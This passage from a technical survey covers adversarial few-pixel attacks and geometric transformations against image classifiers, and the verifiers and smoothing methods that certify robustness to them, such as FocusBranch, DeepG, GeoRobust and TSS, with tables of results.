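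How much damage a few pixels can do depends on how the classifier spreads its weight across the image. If a linear classifier gives 784 pixels equal weights, changing five of them can move its score by at most about 0.6% of the full range, although small changes to every pixel could still add up to a large one. If it puts half its weight on five pixels, changing those five can move the score by up to half the range. In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), Vargas and Su treat weakness to few-pixel changes and weakness to small changes across the whole image as separate. A network that is vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand a one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

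### Searching for the worst pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often changing a single pixel is enough to fool a network. Their search method, differential evolution, starts from 400 random guesses, each a position and a colour. It makes each new guess by adding half the difference between two guesses to a third. (The paper prints a sum instead of a difference, apparently by mistake.) A new guess replaces an old one if it brings the network closer to an error. The search runs for up to 100 rounds and needs only the class probabilities, so it also works on a network whose weights are secret.

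The table shows how often the attack changed the prediction of three networks of the time, using 500 pictures for each.

| Network | Original CIFAR-10, search | Kaggle CIFAR-10, search | Kaggle CIFAR-10, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 22.6% | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network | 35.2% | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG-16 | 31.4% | 63.5% | 15.6% |

The rates on the original pictures measure lost accuracy better, because they count only pictures that the network had classified correctly. The version from the competition site Kaggle includes pictures altered in unpublished ways, such as by rotation, blur and bad pixels. For those pictures, Su and colleagues used each network's own predictions as the true labels. On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet on 16% of 150 photographs by changing one of the 51,529 pixels in each.

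The random column reflects the best of many tries on each picture, so it does not show average-case accuracy. Su and colleagues describe 100 tries per picture, although they also give a figure of 80,000 evaluations for both methods. With 100 tries, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding on a picture where only one random change in 100 works.

The search can also miss the worst case. On the Kaggle pictures it succeeded 86.5% of the time with three pixels and 86.3% with five. On the same network and pictures, the true rate can't fall as the limit grows. (The paper's text assigns both results to the all-convolutional network, but a table caption assigns the second to Network in Network.)

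Later attacks need fewer runs of the network. The original search needed an average of 12,400 to 25,600 runs for each adversarial image. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) describes attack programs that often need a tenth as many runs as earlier methods and can be reused on other classifiers.

In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) ran σ-zero, a gradient-based attack from 2025, on eleven small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with 100 pictures for each. By changing up to three pixels, the attack fooled the networks on 11% of the pictures they had classified correctly. With five pixels the figure was 30%, ranging from 21% to 43% between networks.

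### Why a proof has trillions of cases

A 28×28 picture has 784 pixels, and there are about 2.4×10¹² ways to choose five of them. Each choice defines a box of images in which those five pixels can take any value from black to white and the other 779 stay fixed. A verifier that checked a million boxes a second would need 28 days to check them all for one picture.

A single box around all these images doesn't help, because every pixel takes every possible value somewhere in the ℓ0 ball. The smallest box that contains the ball therefore contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

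### Adding the largest contributions

A linear bound can directly account for a limit on how many pixels change. As in other bound propagation, the verifier first finds a lower bound on the margin that is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values. For each pixel, it then calculates how far changing that pixel alone could lower the sum. If at most k pixels may change, the lowest possible value of the bound is its value for the original picture minus the k largest of these reductions.

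In the following example, a picture has four pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the lower limit on the margin is 0.9 before any change.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Most harmful new value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

With two changes, the limit falls to 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is still positive, so the prediction is safe. If all four pixels could change, the limit would fall to −0.2, which would not show whether the prediction is safe. In a colour picture, each pixel's loss is the sum of the losses from its three colour values. A verifier applies the same rule to the values inside the network and to the final margin.

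Earlier researchers used this rule for greyscale pictures. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends it to colour and explains its geometry. The ℓ0 ball is not convex, because the picture halfway between one with only pixel A changed and one with only pixel B changed has both partly changed, which a one-pixel limit forbids. The smallest convex set that contains the ball is its convex hull. It consists of all pictures with valid pixel values for which the pixels' changes, each expressed as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, add up to at most k. A linear function reaches its minimum over the hull at a corner, and every corner belongs to the ball, so using the hull instead of the ball gives the same minimum.

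A slightly larger set can give a much worse bound. Allowing pixel values outside the range from black to white makes the hull a simpler shape and, for 20 pixels and two changes, increases its volume by only 0.002%. But this shape lets an adversary use both changes on pixel A and push it to 1.5, brighter than white. In the example, the bound would then be 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.1, and the proof would fail.

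Even the exact rule is rarely enough to prove a whole picture robust, because the lines that enclose each ReLU are loose when any pixel may change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the rule with one changed pixel on eight networks, using 100 pictures for each. On a fully connected MNIST network (one in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer), it certified 94 of the 97 pictures that were robust. On four convolutional MNIST networks it certified 136 of 376, and on two Fashion-MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network it certified none.

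The counts of robust pictures are exact because they come from Calzone, a complete verifier. The CIFAR-10 network classified 70 of its 100 pictures correctly, and 61 of those stayed correct under every possible one-pixel change.

### Covering designs

A proof for a large set of pixels also covers every smaller set inside it. If the prediction stays the same while pixels 1, 2 and 3 vary freely, it also stays the same when only 1 and 2 vary. A covering design is a list of large sets, called blocks, such that every small set lies inside at least one of them.

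For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, but these seven blocks of three cover them all:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Seven successful proofs therefore cover all 21 pairs. If the verifier fails on {2,4,6}, the classifier may still be robust to two-pixel changes, because that block allowed three pixels to change. The verifier then checks {2,4}, {2,6} and {4,6} separately, for a total of ten checks.

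The saving is much greater on a real picture. A block of 50 pixels contains about 2.1 million sets of five, so covering all the five-pixel sets in a 28×28 picture takes at least 1.15 million blocks. With blocks of 100 pixels, the minimum is about 32,000. Actual designs need more because the blocks overlap. Larger blocks are also harder to prove safe, and each failed proof leads to further checks, so the best block size depends on the network and the picture.

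### From Calzone to FocusBranch

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented Calzone at the SPLASH 2023 conference. It checks each block of pixels with a fast verifier for boxes and splits the blocks that fail into smaller ones. If a block of exactly k pixels fails, Calzone uses mixed-integer programming to get an exact answer. To choose the block sizes, it first tests random blocks and records how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes.

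Its successor CoVerD (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024, *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*) allows blocks of different sizes within one covering, which gives it more coverings to choose from. It predicts the distribution of block sizes in each candidate and uses this to estimate the total time.

Calzone and CoVerD still prove more than they need to, because they let every pixel in a block change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the rule of the k largest losses to CoVerD, so that at most k pixels in each block change. In the four-pixel example, the block of A, B, C and D then passes for two changes, although the box around it fails. Larger blocks pass, so the program needs fewer of them. On CoVerD's hardest test cases, the rule made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster (geometric mean 3.16), but these cases still took up to five hours per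 picture on eight graphics processors.

FocusBranch, by Deng and colleagues, adds another way to divide the problem. Each case has a set S of pixels and a level l, and allows at most k − l changes outside S. At level k, every change must lie inside S, as in a CoVerD block. At level 0, the case is the whole ℓ0 ball. The levels in between allow cases such as "pixel 12 and any four others", where a single proof covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels.

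To bound a case, FocusBranch adds the l largest losses inside S to the k − l largest among all the remaining pixels. Suppose the limit in the four-pixel example starts at 0.75 instead of 0.9. Two changes could then lower it to −0.05, so the proof for the whole ball fails. But if C is one of the two changed pixels, the loss is at most 0.2 + 0.5, which leaves 0.05. If D is one of them, the loss is at most 0.1 + 0.5, which leaves 0.15. These two proofs cover five of the six pairs, leaving only A and B. In a real network, the verifier also recalculates the lines around each ReLU for every case, which usually tightens the bounds further.

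FocusBranch can split a case by fixing one more changed pixel or by using a covering design. Before it starts, it tests sample cases at every level and chooses the plan with the shortest predicted time.

### What FocusBranch proved

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on thirteen networks. For eleven, they used 100 pictures each from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and changed up to six pixels. For the largest MNIST network and the only CIFAR-10 network, they used ten pictures each and changed up to three pixels. For each network, they excluded pictures that it misclassified and those with a known adversarial example within the pixel limit. They used σ-zero to find these examples for the eleven networks. They then tried to prove the network robust on each remaining picture, with a time limit of 30 minutes (an hour for the largest network).

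With five pixels changed, FocusBranch proved 87.2% of the candidates on the fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on the convolutional ones, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier tool, CoVerD with the convex-hull bound, proved 42.5% and 61.4% respectively.

These percentages leave out the pictures on which the attack had already succeeded, so they are not certified accuracies. The next table counts all 1,100 picture-network pairs across the eleven networks. True worst-case accuracy lies between the values in its last two columns.

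| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| 6 | 33.4% | 58.7% |

Accuracy on the unchanged pictures was 96.2%. With three pixels changed, the attack and the proofs together settle every case, so 85.5% is the exact worst-case accuracy on these pictures. With six pixels changed, a quarter of the cases are unresolved, so the steep fall in certified accuracy between four and six pixels is partly due to the verifier's limits.

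The comparison between the tools favours FocusBranch in some respects. CoVerD might have proved more with the five hours per picture that earlier papers allowed. Five of the six fully connected networks had also been trained against pixel changes. FocusBranch proved 90.7% of the candidates on those five networks and 69.1% on the sixth.

Much of the gain also seems to come from running many cases in parallel, which the earlier tool can't do. On one fully connected network with 70 candidates, FocusBranch proved 61 and the earlier tool proved 31. When Deng and colleagues restricted FocusBranch to covering designs, essentially the older method of dividing the problem, it proved 56. With only the other type of split, it proved 49. The new way of dividing the problem therefore accounts for only five of the 30 additional proofs on this network.

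Network size is still the main obstacle. On the largest network, which has 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine candidates at three pixels, taking an average of 13 minutes each. On CIFAR-10, it proved four of five.

### Classifying from random subsets of pixels

For larger networks, the alternative is randomized ablation, introduced by Levine and Feizi. Like Gaussian smoothing, it certifies a vote, whose shares the program estimates from a sample. For each vote, the program keeps e randomly chosen pixels out of d, blanks the rest and classifies what remains. An adversary who changes r pixels can affect a vote only if at least one of those pixels is among the e that the program keeps. The probability of this is

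Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e)/C(d, e),

where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e items from d. The winning class can lose at most a share Δ of the votes, and its rival can gain at most Δ. The prediction is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than 2Δ.

If the program keeps 45 of a digit's 784 pixels and the adversary changes five, Δ is 25.6%, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 51 percentage points. If it keeps only 20 pixels, a lead of just over 24 points is enough, but the network has much less information for classifying the digit.

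Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) tighten this certificate in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. Every vote share is a whole-number multiple of 1/C(d, e), so they round the estimated limits to the nearest possible value in the favourable direction. They prove that, for a single predicted class, no larger radius can be certified without assumptions about the underlying network. The rounding makes almost no practical difference, since there are more than 10⁷⁰ ways to keep 45 pixels out of 784.

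The more useful extension covers systems that return several likely labels. To push the correct label out of the top three, an adversary must raise three rivals above it, and those rivals have to share the votes that the adversary can influence. Suppose the correct label has 40% of the votes, its rivals have 30%, 20% and 10%, and Δ, the share the adversary can influence, is 10%. The 10-point lead is too small to certify first place. But the correct label keeps at least 30%, and the weakest rival can reach only 20%, so the correct label is certain to stay in the top three.

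On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues certified that the correct label stays in the top three for 69.2% of pictures when an adversary changes any five pixels. A certificate converted from Gaussian smoothing covered only 9.0%. Turning five pixels from black to white changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of √15, about 3.9, and Gaussian smoothing rarely certifies changes that large. Ablation scales to large networks but, like Gaussian smoothing, needs many runs for each picture and certifies only the vote over those runs.

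### Patches

An adversary who puts a sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they are all next to one another, which leaves far fewer cases to check. A 5×5 patch fits into a 28×28 picture in 576 positions, whereas there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 25 pixels freely. A verifier can check each position separately, or cover all 576 with 144 blocks of 6×6 pixels. Each position leaves 25 pixels free, however, so each proof is harder than one for five pixels. A certificate for any five changed pixels covers a 2×2 patch but not a 3×3 one.

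Ablation is also simpler for patches, because the program can use a fixed set of views instead of random ones. For example, it can classify a 28-pixel-wide picture from each of 28 vertical bands that are four pixels wide and wrap round at the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight bands, so a lead of more than 16 votes guarantees the result. The guarantee has no sampling error because the program checks every band.

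## How do classifiers cope with rotation, shift and scaling, and what can be certified?

A rotation, shift or scaling has only a few parameters, so a harmful one is much easier to find than a harmful pattern of noise. Proving that none exists is harder than one might expect with so few parameters, because pixel values rise and fall irregularly as the picture turns.

### Where each new pixel gets its value

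Software computes each pixel (x, y) of the new picture, with coordinates measured from the centre, by finding which point of the original lands there and reading the value at that point. The table gives the formulas in the form used in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026).

| Change | Magnitude | Point to read in the original | Movement of a pixel 16 pixels from the centre |
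|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle θ | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) | 0.28 pixels per degree |
| Translation | shift (v₁, v₂) | (x − v₁, y − v₂) | the shift itself |
| Scaling | factor λ | (x/λ, y/λ) | about 0.16 pixels per 1% |
| Shear | factor m | (x − my, y) | up to 0.16 pixels per 1% |

The last column shows how large each certified range really is. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 picture extends 16 pixels from its centre to each edge, so scaling it by 1% moves the middle of each edge by only about a sixth of a pixel.

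The point to read usually lies between pixels, and the most common remedy is bilinear interpolation. If the point is a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down between four pixels p₁ (top left), p₂ (top right), p₃ (bottom left) and p₄ (bottom right), the new value is

(1 − a)(1 − b)p₁ + a(1 − b)p₂ + (1 − a)b·p₃ + ab·p₄.

This averaging can reduce accuracy by itself. A half-pixel shift turns one-pixel-wide black and white stripes into uniform grey, while a whole-pixel shift leaves them sharp. Accuracy can therefore dip at fractional shifts and recover at whole ones. Turning a picture upside down, as VLM-RobustBench does, needs no averaging, so the resulting drop in accuracy must have another cause.

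The borders have a similar effect. Rotating a square picture by 10 degrees leaves about 7% of the frame empty, and 30 degrees leaves about 15%. Software may fill these corners with black, repeat the nearest pixels or mirror the picture. Black corners are invisible on a handwritten digit with a black background, but they add four dark triangles to a photograph. Cropping removes the triangles, but enlarging the crop to full size magnifies the object. After a 30-degree rotation, the largest centred upright square that fits inside the rotated picture has 54% of the original area, so the object is magnified 1.37 times. A tester can separate these effects from the effect of rotation by also measuring the classifier's accuracy on unrotated pictures with the same blur, corners or crop.

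### Random draws, grids and the worst case

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) showed that a slight rotation can fool a network. According to *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the same work also found that random sampling is enough to find harmful transformations, while gradient-based attacks perform poorly. The score rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so an attack that moves downhill soon gets stuck in a shallow dip.

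Testing a grid of values soon takes a lot of computation when several parameters vary together. Rotating a photograph by up to 20 degrees either way in one-degree steps, and shifting it by up to 22 whole pixels left or right and up or down, gives 41 × 45 × 45 = 83,025 versions.

Wang and colleagues compared grid search with random search, keeping the most harmful transformation that each found for each picture. Their ResNet-50 classified 74% of unchanged ImageNet photographs correctly. Both searches reduced its accuracy to 58% under rotations of up to 20 degrees. When they combined rotation with shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%, random search reduced accuracy to 49% and grid search to 46%. Random search is thus a good attack that takes little computation when only one parameter varies, but it misses more failures as parameters are added.

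### Why the end points prove nothing

Suppose a row of the picture contains the values 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the picture shifts right by two pixels. The position that held 0.2 takes the value 0.8 after one pixel and 0.1 after two. Someone who checked only the start and end would miss the peak and conclude that the value stays between 0.1 and 0.2. The classifier's margin, its lead over the rival class, can also change this way between rotations, so that it is positive at −10 and 10 degrees but negative at 3.

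Testing a grid of shifts leaves smaller gaps, but the shifts between grid points remain untested. At steps of 0.4 pixels, the position takes the values 0.2, 0.44, 0.68, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.1, so the highest tested value is 0.68. To bound the value at the shifts in between, the tester needs a limit on how fast it can change. Neighbouring pixels in this row differ by at most 0.7, so the value changes by at most 0.7 per pixel of shift. Every untested shift lies within 0.2 pixels of a tested one, so the value cannot exceed 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.82. This bound is sound and only slightly above the true peak.

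The limit on the rate of change is a Lipschitz constant, which also limits a network's sensitivity to noise. With a proven constant for the whole chain, from the angle to the margin, testing a fine enough grid would amount to a proof, but for an ordinary deep network that constant is usually too large to be useful. One solution is to estimate the constant from the tests, but the result is then no longer a proof. The other is to prove a constant only for how the pixel values change with the angle, which is easy to calculate, and use a verifier for the network.

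### GeoRobust

GeoRobust, the program by Wang and colleagues, uses the first approach. It treats the set of allowed parameters as a box and measures the margin at the centre. It then divides the box into thirds, measures the margin at the new centres, and chooses which boxes to divide next, favouring those with low margins and large unexplored ones. Every box is eventually divided, so if the margin is a continuous function of the parameters, the search must come arbitrarily close to the worst transformation.

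This guarantee concerns the long run. With n parameters, the error remaining after T rounds is below K/(T + 1)^(1/n), where K is the Lipschitz constant. With four parameters (an angle, a scale and two shifts), halving this bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. Because K is unknown, the formula can't show whether a particular run has used enough rounds.

GeoRobust also reports a "verified" accuracy. It takes the lowest margin found, subtracts the largest slope observed times the size of the surrounding box, and counts the image as verified if the result is positive. This is an estimate, because the true slope may be steeper than any observed and the true lowest margin may lie in another box. In the row of three pixels, measuring only at shifts of 0 and 2 would suggest a slope of 0.05 instead of 0.7.

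The table gives results for 11 of the 18 ImageNet classifiers in the comparison, under the same combination of rotation, shift and scaling. ViT, Swin and BEiT are transformers.

| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Unchanged images | Worst transformation found | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
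| ResNet-101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

Accuracy on unchanged photographs is a poor guide to accuracy under geometric changes. Swin and ResNet-101 differ by 0.2 points on unchanged photographs and by almost 20 points under the worst transformation found. Neither residual networks nor transformers are more robust as a group.

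There is only thin evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusions that larger networks are more robust and that depth helps more than width. Across all 18 classifiers, the correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy under the worst transformation found is about 0.4, but it drops to about 0.1 without the two largest models. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 differ in depth, but their accuracies under attack are within half a point of one another. The deeper two look better only in the "verified" column, which also depends on how good the slope estimates are. BEiT does better than a ViT with more parameters, which suggests that training matters at least as much as size.

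H²V, a more recent program from Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (2025), applies the same general approach to networks from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152 and to vision transformers. It runs a single curve through the space of all parameter combinations, so it has to search along only one dimension. Two close points on the curve can be farther apart in the original space, so the program needs a looser rule than a constant limit on slope. It uses a Hölder condition and estimates the constant as it runs. Zhang and colleagues state conditions under which the result is a proof, and acknowledge that it can be wrong outside them. They found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks, including SoundnessBench. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless class the method as unsound, which is the safer label wherever those conditions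 are unconfirmed.

### DeepG: lines around every pixel

DeepG uses the second approach and proves bounds on the pixel values. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with one pixel of a handwritten digit as the image rotates from 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians).

DeepG first samples the pixel's value at several angles, getting 0.98 at 0.1 radians, 0.97 at 0.2, 0.92 at 0.4, 0.79 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.7. It then finds the straight line that is closest to these five points on average without going above any of them. This line is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. It is not yet a valid lower limit for the whole range, because at φ = 0 it equals 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value of 1.

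DeepG next calculates how far the line can rise above the true value anywhere in the range, which is called the violation. It divides the range into pieces and bounds the violation in each by taking its value at the midpoint and adding its greatest possible slope times half the width of the piece. It keeps dividing the piece with the highest bound until the answer is accurate to a chosen tolerance. In the example, the result is 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by their sum gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, a proven lower limit at every angle in the range. The same procedure gives an upper line.

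Finally, DeepG passes the two lines for every pixel to a verifier, which propagates the bounds through the network. Unlike plain intervals, the lines preserve some information about how pixels change together. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, intervals certified none of the correctly classified MNIST digits, while DeepG certified 77%. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, intervals certified 28.4% and DeepG certified 87.8%.

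These shares cover only correctly classified images. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 71.2%, so its certified accuracy was about 62.5%. The networks were small, with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. On a larger residual network, Balunović and colleagues reduced the range to 2 degrees and certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images, which took almost nine minutes per image.

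### Better lines or narrower ranges

A single line fits a peak badly. In the row of three pixels, the value rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.1, and the best straight upper limit is no better than a flat line at 0.8. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two lines and takes the lower one at each point. The lines 0.2 + 0.6s and 1.5 − 0.7s, where s is the shift, follow this peak exactly and halve the area between the upper and lower limits. To make such bounds sound, the program measures the largest amount by which the pixel value crosses them anywhere in the range and moves the lines by that amount, as DeepG does.

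The verifier requires the allowed set to be convex, so the upper limit must follow the lowest of several lines. Such a limit can trace a peak but not a valley, so the method helps little with pixel values that have many peaks and valleys.

On a convolutional MNIST network, with rotations of up to 10 degrees treated as a single range, Batten and colleagues certified 48% of 50 images with two lines, compared with 20% with one. The gain was much smaller when they divided the range first. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 2 degrees and shear of up to 2%, DeepG had certified 54.2% of correctly classified images. A stronger verifier raised this to 65.0% with single lines, and the piecewise lines added one percentage point.

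For one small network under shear, the verifier reported counterexamples for 80% of the images with single lines and 74% with piecewise lines, and proved the rest robust in both cases. At least three of the 50 images therefore had a counterexample under single lines but a proof of robustness under piecewise lines. If the proofs are sound, those counterexamples lay inside the loose enclosure but were not real sheared images.

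Batten and colleagues avoid dividing the range because each part needs its own run of the verifier. Cohen and colleagues' program, Super-DeepG, speeds up those runs instead. The best line below a set of points must touch at least one of them, so the program can calculate the best line through each sampled point and keep the best of these lines, without a general-purpose optimiser. It also replaces DeepG's step-by-step search for the largest violation with one fine, evenly spaced grid. Both calculations can then run for all pixels at once on a graphics processor.

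Each row of the table shows results for a separate network on the first 100 test images. Certified shares are out of all 100 images, and times are per image.

| Data and range | Clean accuracy | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98%, 211 s | 98%, 0.40 s |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 99% | 98%, 461 s | 98%, 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65%, 2,390 s | 65%, 7.6 s |
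| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 79% | 69%, 248 s | 75%, 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shear up to 2% | 72% | 69%, 278 s | 69%, 0.71 s |

Super-DeepG is up to more than 500 times faster than DeepG, partly because it ran on a GPU while DeepG ran on a CPU. Sampling fewer angles cuts the CIFAR-10 rotation time further, to 1.9 seconds, without changing the certified share.

Dividing the rotations into smaller ranges improved certification more than using better lines. With the MNIST rotations divided into ten parts, piecewise lines certified 91 of the 98 correctly classified digits in 28.3 seconds each, and Super-DeepG certified 86. With 60 parts, Super-DeepG certified all 98. Worst-case accuracy on these 100 images is therefore exactly 98%, and the earlier shortfalls came from loose bounds, not the classifier.

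On TinyImageNet, which has 64×64 pictures in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, 36% for scaling of up to 2% and 48% for shear of up to 2%. The network's clean accuracy was 59%. Real camera mounts can tilt by more than 5 degrees, so even this much faster tool falls well short of certifying the rotations a classifier may meet in use.

### Training for geometric certificates

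Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in different ways and tested shifts of up to two pixels in both directions. They attacked each digit with 100 random shifts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeded | DeepG certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| With randomly shifted digits | 99.0% | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Against small worst-case pixel changes | 98.9% | 45.5% | 20.2% |
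| Both | 99.1% | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Training on shifted digits stops most attacks, but for about half the digits, the attack fails and the verifier still can't certify the result. Training against small pixel changes helps close this gap because the set of pictures the verifier checks includes many that are not true shifts, and these look like shifted digits with noise added.

Yang and colleagues introduced certified geometric training (CGT) in 2022 to train a network to suit a particular verifier, FGV. FGV uses only simple intervals but divides the range of transformations into very small parts. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with CGT, it checked 100,000 parts in about a second per image and certified 63.2% of 10,000 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, FGV never certified more than 23%, even with ten million parts, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

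Cohen and colleagues describe DeepG's networks as having no geometric training, which is misleading, since their developers had trained them on transformed images. The TinyImageNet network is a clearer test because it had no such training. Its certified accuracy was 48% for shear and 36% for scaling, compared with 19.4% and 15.9% for a CGT network. The CGT networks had clean accuracies of only 26% to 27%, which limited how high their certified accuracy could be. The networks also differ in design, so training may not explain the whole difference, but special training no longer looks necessary for a useful geometric certificate.

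### Smoothing over transformations

Verifiers still struggle with full-size photographs, for which smoothing is the main alternative. In its simplest form, smoothing classifies many randomly transformed copies of a picture and takes a vote. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) explain in *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing) why this works for some changes but not for rotation.

A change is "resolvable" if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter. For example, a shift of three pixels followed by one of four is a shift of seven, provided nothing is lost at the border. For such a change, the adversary's shift moves the centre of the random shifts used in smoothing, so the smoothing proof applies with distance measured in pixels of shift. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the winning class has 95% of the votes, shifts of up to about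 16 pixels cannot change the winning class.

Interpolation breaks this rule. If a white pixel on a black background moves by half a pixel, it becomes two pixels of value 0.5. A second half-pixel shift gives three pixels of values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas a single whole-pixel shift would give one white pixel. Rotating twice by 10 degrees also differs from rotating once by 20 degrees. Li and colleagues call rotation and scaling "differentially resolvable", because the difference between two rotated versions of a picture can still be treated as a resolvable change that adds a number to each pixel value.

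The certificate for rotation therefore uses Gaussian noise on the pixels. The program rotates the picture to a series of angles and calculates a certified ℓ2 (Euclidean) radius for each rotated version. It must then show that the picture at every angle in between falls within the radius of one of these versions. It samples a second, finer layer of angles between each neighbouring pair, measures how far those pictures are from the nearest certified one, and adds a Lipschitz allowance for the angles between samples. If the greatest possible distance is 0.3 and all the certified radii are above 0.3, the whole range is covered. Using two layers saves time because the fine layer only requires rotating and comparing pictures, while each angle in the coarse layer needs many runs of the network.

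With this method, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30 degrees. They describe this as the first substantial certified result of its kind on ImageNet. Certification took about 20 minutes per photograph, according to Wang and colleagues.

### Comparing the guarantees

Wang and colleagues place the three kinds of result side by side, together with a grid search.

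| Data and range | Grid search | GeoRobust | TSS | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.4% | at most 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74.8% | 74.8% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 66.4% | 66.4% | 63.6% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 58.8% | 0.0% |

They conclude that GeoRobust outperforms the other methods, but the columns measure different things. DeepG's figures are proven for a single deterministic network, and its 62.5% on CIFAR-10 comes from a different network with a clean accuracy of 71.2%. The TSS figures are certified with high confidence, but only for a smoothed classifier's vote. GeoRobust's figures rest on estimated slopes, so a higher figure does not mean a stronger guarantee.

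GeoRobust matched the grid exactly, which is still good evidence that GeoRobust's estimates are accurate for one parameter. For rotation, shift and scaling combined, the two limits for ResNet-50 were 54.0% and 31.1%, so 22.9% of the images remained undecided even if the estimates were right.

### Camera movements and free deformations

A camera can also turn sideways or move closer to one side of the scene, which makes parallel lines converge. For a flat surface, such as a runway, a homography describes the change. Each new coordinate is one linear expression in x and y divided by another, so the far side of the surface shrinks more than the near side. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends proven linear bounds on pixel values to these movements and uses them to find weaknesses to camera motion in a runway classifier.

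Objects in a scene can also move separately. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates DeepG-style bounds for each object and combines them into bounds for the whole image. Its networks control simulated machines, such as a pendulum, instead of classifying images.

The most general geometric change moves each pixel separately, so that x′(p) = x(p + τ(p)), where the vector field τ holds two numbers for each pixel. For a 32×32 image, τ has 2,048 parameters. Halving the range of each would create 2^2,048 parts, so the range splitting that makes Super-DeepG effective cannot work here.

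Limiting the length of the displacements is not enough to preserve the label either. Suppose a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. If every pixel may move independently by up to one pixel, each pixel can take any value from black to white, so the family contains every greyscale picture of that size. A meaningful magnitude must therefore also limit how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ.

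## How do classifiers cope with changes of brightness, contrast and hue, and what can be certified?

Like a rotation, a colour change has only a few parameters, but it leaves every pixel in place, so certification doesn't have to account for the blending of neighbouring pixels. This makes colour changes easier to certify than rotations, even on full-size photographs. But without special training or a certificate, a classifier can lose most of its accuracy when an adversary chooses the colours.

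### One pixel under six changes

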